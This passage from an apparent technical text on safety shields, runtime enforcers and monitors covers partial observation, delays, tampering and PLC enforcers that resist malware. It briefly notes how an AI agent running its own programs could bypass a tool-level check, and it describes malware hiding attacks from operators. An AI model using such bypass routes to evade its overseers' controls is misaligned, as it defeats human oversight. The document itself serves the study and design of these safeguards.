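In the driving simulator's pedestrian tests, rounding errors also occasionally took the car to a state with no allowed action, yet it never violated the safety rule. The model was pessimistic, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues observe that the worst case it assumes often doesn't occur. In those states, though, the car's safety depended on how the pedestrians actually behaved, not on the proof.

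### The shield observes the state correctly

A shield often cannot determine the exact state. Carr and colleagues therefore let it track the set B of all states that fit the observations so far, which they call the belief support. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′, and s′ can produce z }.

The shield allows an action only if every set of states B′ that could result is winning. A set is winning if a single strategy avoids errors from every state in it.

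A set of possible states can be losing even if each state in it is winning. Suppose a car in fog is too close to an obstacle to brake in time, and the obstacle is in either the left or the right lane. If the car's sensors could locate the obstacle, the car could steer into the other lane, but in the fog either choice may cause a crash. The shield must therefore slow the car down before it enters the fog.

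The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. However, Carr and colleagues computed the shield for each of six small grid tasks within a few minutes. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal without meeting a moving robot. At one point the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent used its scanner instead, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

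Agents without a shield violated the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never violated them. The study doesn't measure how many more actions a shield with full information would have allowed, but it does show that partial observation had a large effect on learning. When the researchers made the tasks fully observable, even unshielded agents quickly learned the best policy, whereas agents with partial observation sometimes failed to learn the task. Shielded agents earned more reward than unshielded ones in both settings, so the shield did not cause this loss.

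The guarantee assumes that B contains the true state. If a camera classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, B may contain only states without a pedestrian, and the shield will let the car drive on. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Engineers can add sensor errors to the model, which makes B larger. In the traffic light example, if the detector can miss an ambulance at any time, a reading of p = 0 never rules one out, so the only safe choice is to keep the light red permanently. A probabilistic shield avoids this but gives a weaker guarantee.

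### The shield observes the state in time

A correct observation can arrive too late. Suppose the traffic light's shield receives p one step late. Any green it allows might coincide with an ambulance's arrival, so again only permanent red is safe. The engineers could solve this by moving the detector further up the road, so that its signal arrives a step before the rule applies.

In systems with more room to react, a shield can allow for a delay of up to δ steps. Cano Córdoba and colleagues build such shields as follows:

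1. The shield stores the last δ actions, whose results it has not yet observed.
2. The last observed state and these actions determine where the system could be now.
3. The shield allows a new action only if the system can avoid errors from all of these states, even though later observations will also be late.
4. If it has to replace an action, it picks one that leaves the possible states as far as possible from danger on average.

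The amount of calculation can grow exponentially with the delay. To reduce the work, the algorithm solves the game for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is losing with a short delay is also losing with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it early.

In the pedestrian test, each step lasted half a second and a pedestrian could move 1 m per step. With a delay of three steps, the shield had to allow for a pedestrian up to 3 m from the last observed position, so it braked earlier.

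In a second test, which measured the loss, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The table shows averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each. The last column gives the time to compute the shield for the pedestrian test.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions | Computing time, pedestrian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 s |
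| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 9 s |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 34 s |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 119 s |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures, and about half of that drop came from the first step. The guarantee also holds only up to the assumed maximum delay, so a shield built for three steps gives no assurance if a message takes four.

### The controller copes with being overruled

The bus arbiter described earlier lost time after its shield blocked a single signal. In the run Bloem and colleagues describe, the arbiter starts a four-beat transfer at step 3, while the bus is not ready. A beat counts only when the bus is ready, but a bug makes the arbiter count one anyway.

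| Step | Beats left on the bus | Beats left by the arbiter's count | Arbiter's start signal | Start signal after the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (blocked) |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bus is free from step 8, but the arbiter is still counting down the transfer that the shield blocked at step 7. At step 11 the two counts match again, and the next transfer can start normally.

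The lost time grows with the length of the imagined transfer. Engineers can avoid this delay by using a pre-shield or by sending the corrected output back to the controller, but either option may require changing the controller.

Industrial controllers (PLCs) work in scan cycles, reading their sensors, computing and then sending commands, so an enforcer can resynchronise with them at the start of each cycle. After a wrong command, the enforcer of Lanotte and colleagues suppresses further incorrect commands until the end of the cycle, completes the cycle with safe commands if necessary, and starts the next one together with the PLC. This is enough if the PLC bases its commands only on new readings, but a PLC that also uses its earlier commands may stay out of sync for longer. In the water plant, for example, the third PLC keeps its pump on at a medium water level if it has already switched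 the pump on. If an enforcer blocked the first command to switch the pump on, the PLC could keep repeating it until the level became low.

### Nobody can bypass or alter the shield

The last three premises on the list are older than shields. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another resource. Despite its name, it is an enforcer in the terminology used here. The classical requirements are that programs cannot bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely.

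A shield can be bypassed without anyone intending harm. If a maintenance switch connects directly to a traffic light's lamps, the shield can't correct what a technician does with the switch. If an AI agent can run its own programs, a wrapper that checks only calls to the email tool won't intercept messages those programs send.

Engineers may also remove a shield on purpose, for instance because it is too strict. Carr and colleagues tested this with agents that had trained behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, either switching the shield off at once or applying it with a gradually falling probability. After training, agents that had never had a shield committed 1,023 violations, compared with 502 for agents whose shield was switched off at once and 5 for agents whose shield was phased out. The agents in this last group had learned most of what the shield enforced, but they no longer had a guarantee.

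Protection against tampering can make the specification harder to repair. Lanotte and colleagues put their enforcers on separate chips without internet or USB access and allow no changes to them during operation. They argue that this is practical because the rules follow from the physics of the plant, so engineers can update the PLCs without changing the enforcers. But if a rule is too weak, as with the valve, someone has to take the enforcer out of operation to change it.

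Some shields are small enough to check completely. The one for the arbiter's transfer rule has only 77 logic gates and four one-bit memory cells. Others depend on much larger programs. De Niza and colleagues used a general logic solver to check each drone command during flight, so their enforcer is only as reliable as that solver. If a shield is a table computed from a model with billions of states, nobody can inspect every entry, so engineers have to check the program that generated it.

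### Enforcing rules on a compromised controller

Lanotte and colleagues designed their enforcers for PLCs that an attacker may already control. They cite attacks such as Stuxnet, which reprogrammed the controllers of Iranian nuclear centrifuges. They assume that malware can infect several PLCs at once and coordinate them. It can forge or drop commands to pumps and valves, change sensor readings inside a PLC, and forge or drop messages between PLCs. They also assume that it can't alter the sensors, the signals on their way from the sensors, or the enforcers.

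The rules concern events within a limited number of scan cycles. The table shows four of the types, with examples from the water plant.

| Type of rule | Example | Damage it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| After A, B in every cycle for a set time | When tank 3 is low, its pump stays off while the tank refills | The pump runs dry |
| After A, B within a set time | After a request to open the valve, the valve closes again before tank 2 can overflow | Tank 2 overflows |
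| After A, no B for a set time | When tank 2 is full, its PLC does not ask for more water | Tank 2 overflows |
| Not both A and B within a set time | The valve does not both open and close within 10 seconds | The valve wears out |

If the PLC sends a forbidden command, the enforcer suppresses it. If the PLC doesn't send a command that a rule requires, the enforcer waits until the PLC signals the end of its cycle, then sends a safe sequence of commands before letting the cycle end. C², an earlier design by McLaughlin, can block commands but can't send any, so it could not have closed the valve for the PLC.

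Sending a whole sequence takes time, and a PLC shuts down if a cycle exceeds a fixed limit. Lanotte and colleagues therefore assume that a PLC normally finishes a cycle in less than half that limit. In practice they could relax this assumption, because their enforcers ran at least a thousand times as fast as the PLCs.

They tested five attacks using real PLC software and enforcer chips connected to the simulated plant. In one, malware in the second PLC subtracted 30 from the measured water level, so tank 2 never appeared full. The enforcer reads the sensors before the PLC does, so it had the true level and sent the request to close the valve. In another, malware rapidly opened and closed the valve while the level in tank 2 stayed normal, so an operator watching only that level would have noticed nothing.

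With suitable rules, the enforcers stopped all five attacks. The researchers wrote those rules to prevent the same kinds of damage that the attacks aimed to cause, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not that the rules would cover an unexpected attack.

Lanotte and colleagues leave two problems to future work. If an attacker alters a sensor, the enforcer receives the same false reading as the PLC. Strong measurement noise could also make a healthy PLC look compromised and trigger wrong corrections. Their threat model assumes that malware never delays a PLC long enough to shut it down. They reason that an attacker who wants to take control of the plant would not want this, but one who only wants to stop the water supply might.

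### What a monitor needs

A monitor that only reports violations depends on fewer premises, and the consequences are usually milder when one of them fails.

| Premise | If it fails for a shield | If it fails for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the harm | Harm occurs although the rules hold | Harm occurs without an alarm |
| The model is complete | The shield may allow a fatal output | No effect, unless the monitor uses a model for prediction |
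| Observations are correct | Wrong corrections, or none | Wrong reports |
| Observations are in time | Corrections may come too late | Reports come late |
| The controller copes with being overruled | The system may stand idle | Not needed |
| Every output passes through | Unchecked outputs take effect | Violations go unreported |
| Nobody alters the component | An attacker controls the outputs | An attacker can hide or invent violations |
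| The component works as designed | A bug can cause unsafe outputs | A bug can cause wrong reports |

The failures in the last column can change an output only if the monitor's alarms trigger an automatic response. However, a monitor's guarantee covers only the reporting of violations.

A monitor can check other assumptions behind a shield's guarantee during operation, besides a vehicle's braking rate. For example, "the environment makes only moves that the model allows" and "no observation is more than three steps old" are both safety properties. A monitor can check the first if it observes the relevant states, and the second if each observation has a reliable time stamp. It can't check in this way whether the specification covers the harm that the shield is meant to prevent.

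The response to such an alarm must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. On the wet road described earlier, a fallback controller designed for dry roads would also start braking too late.
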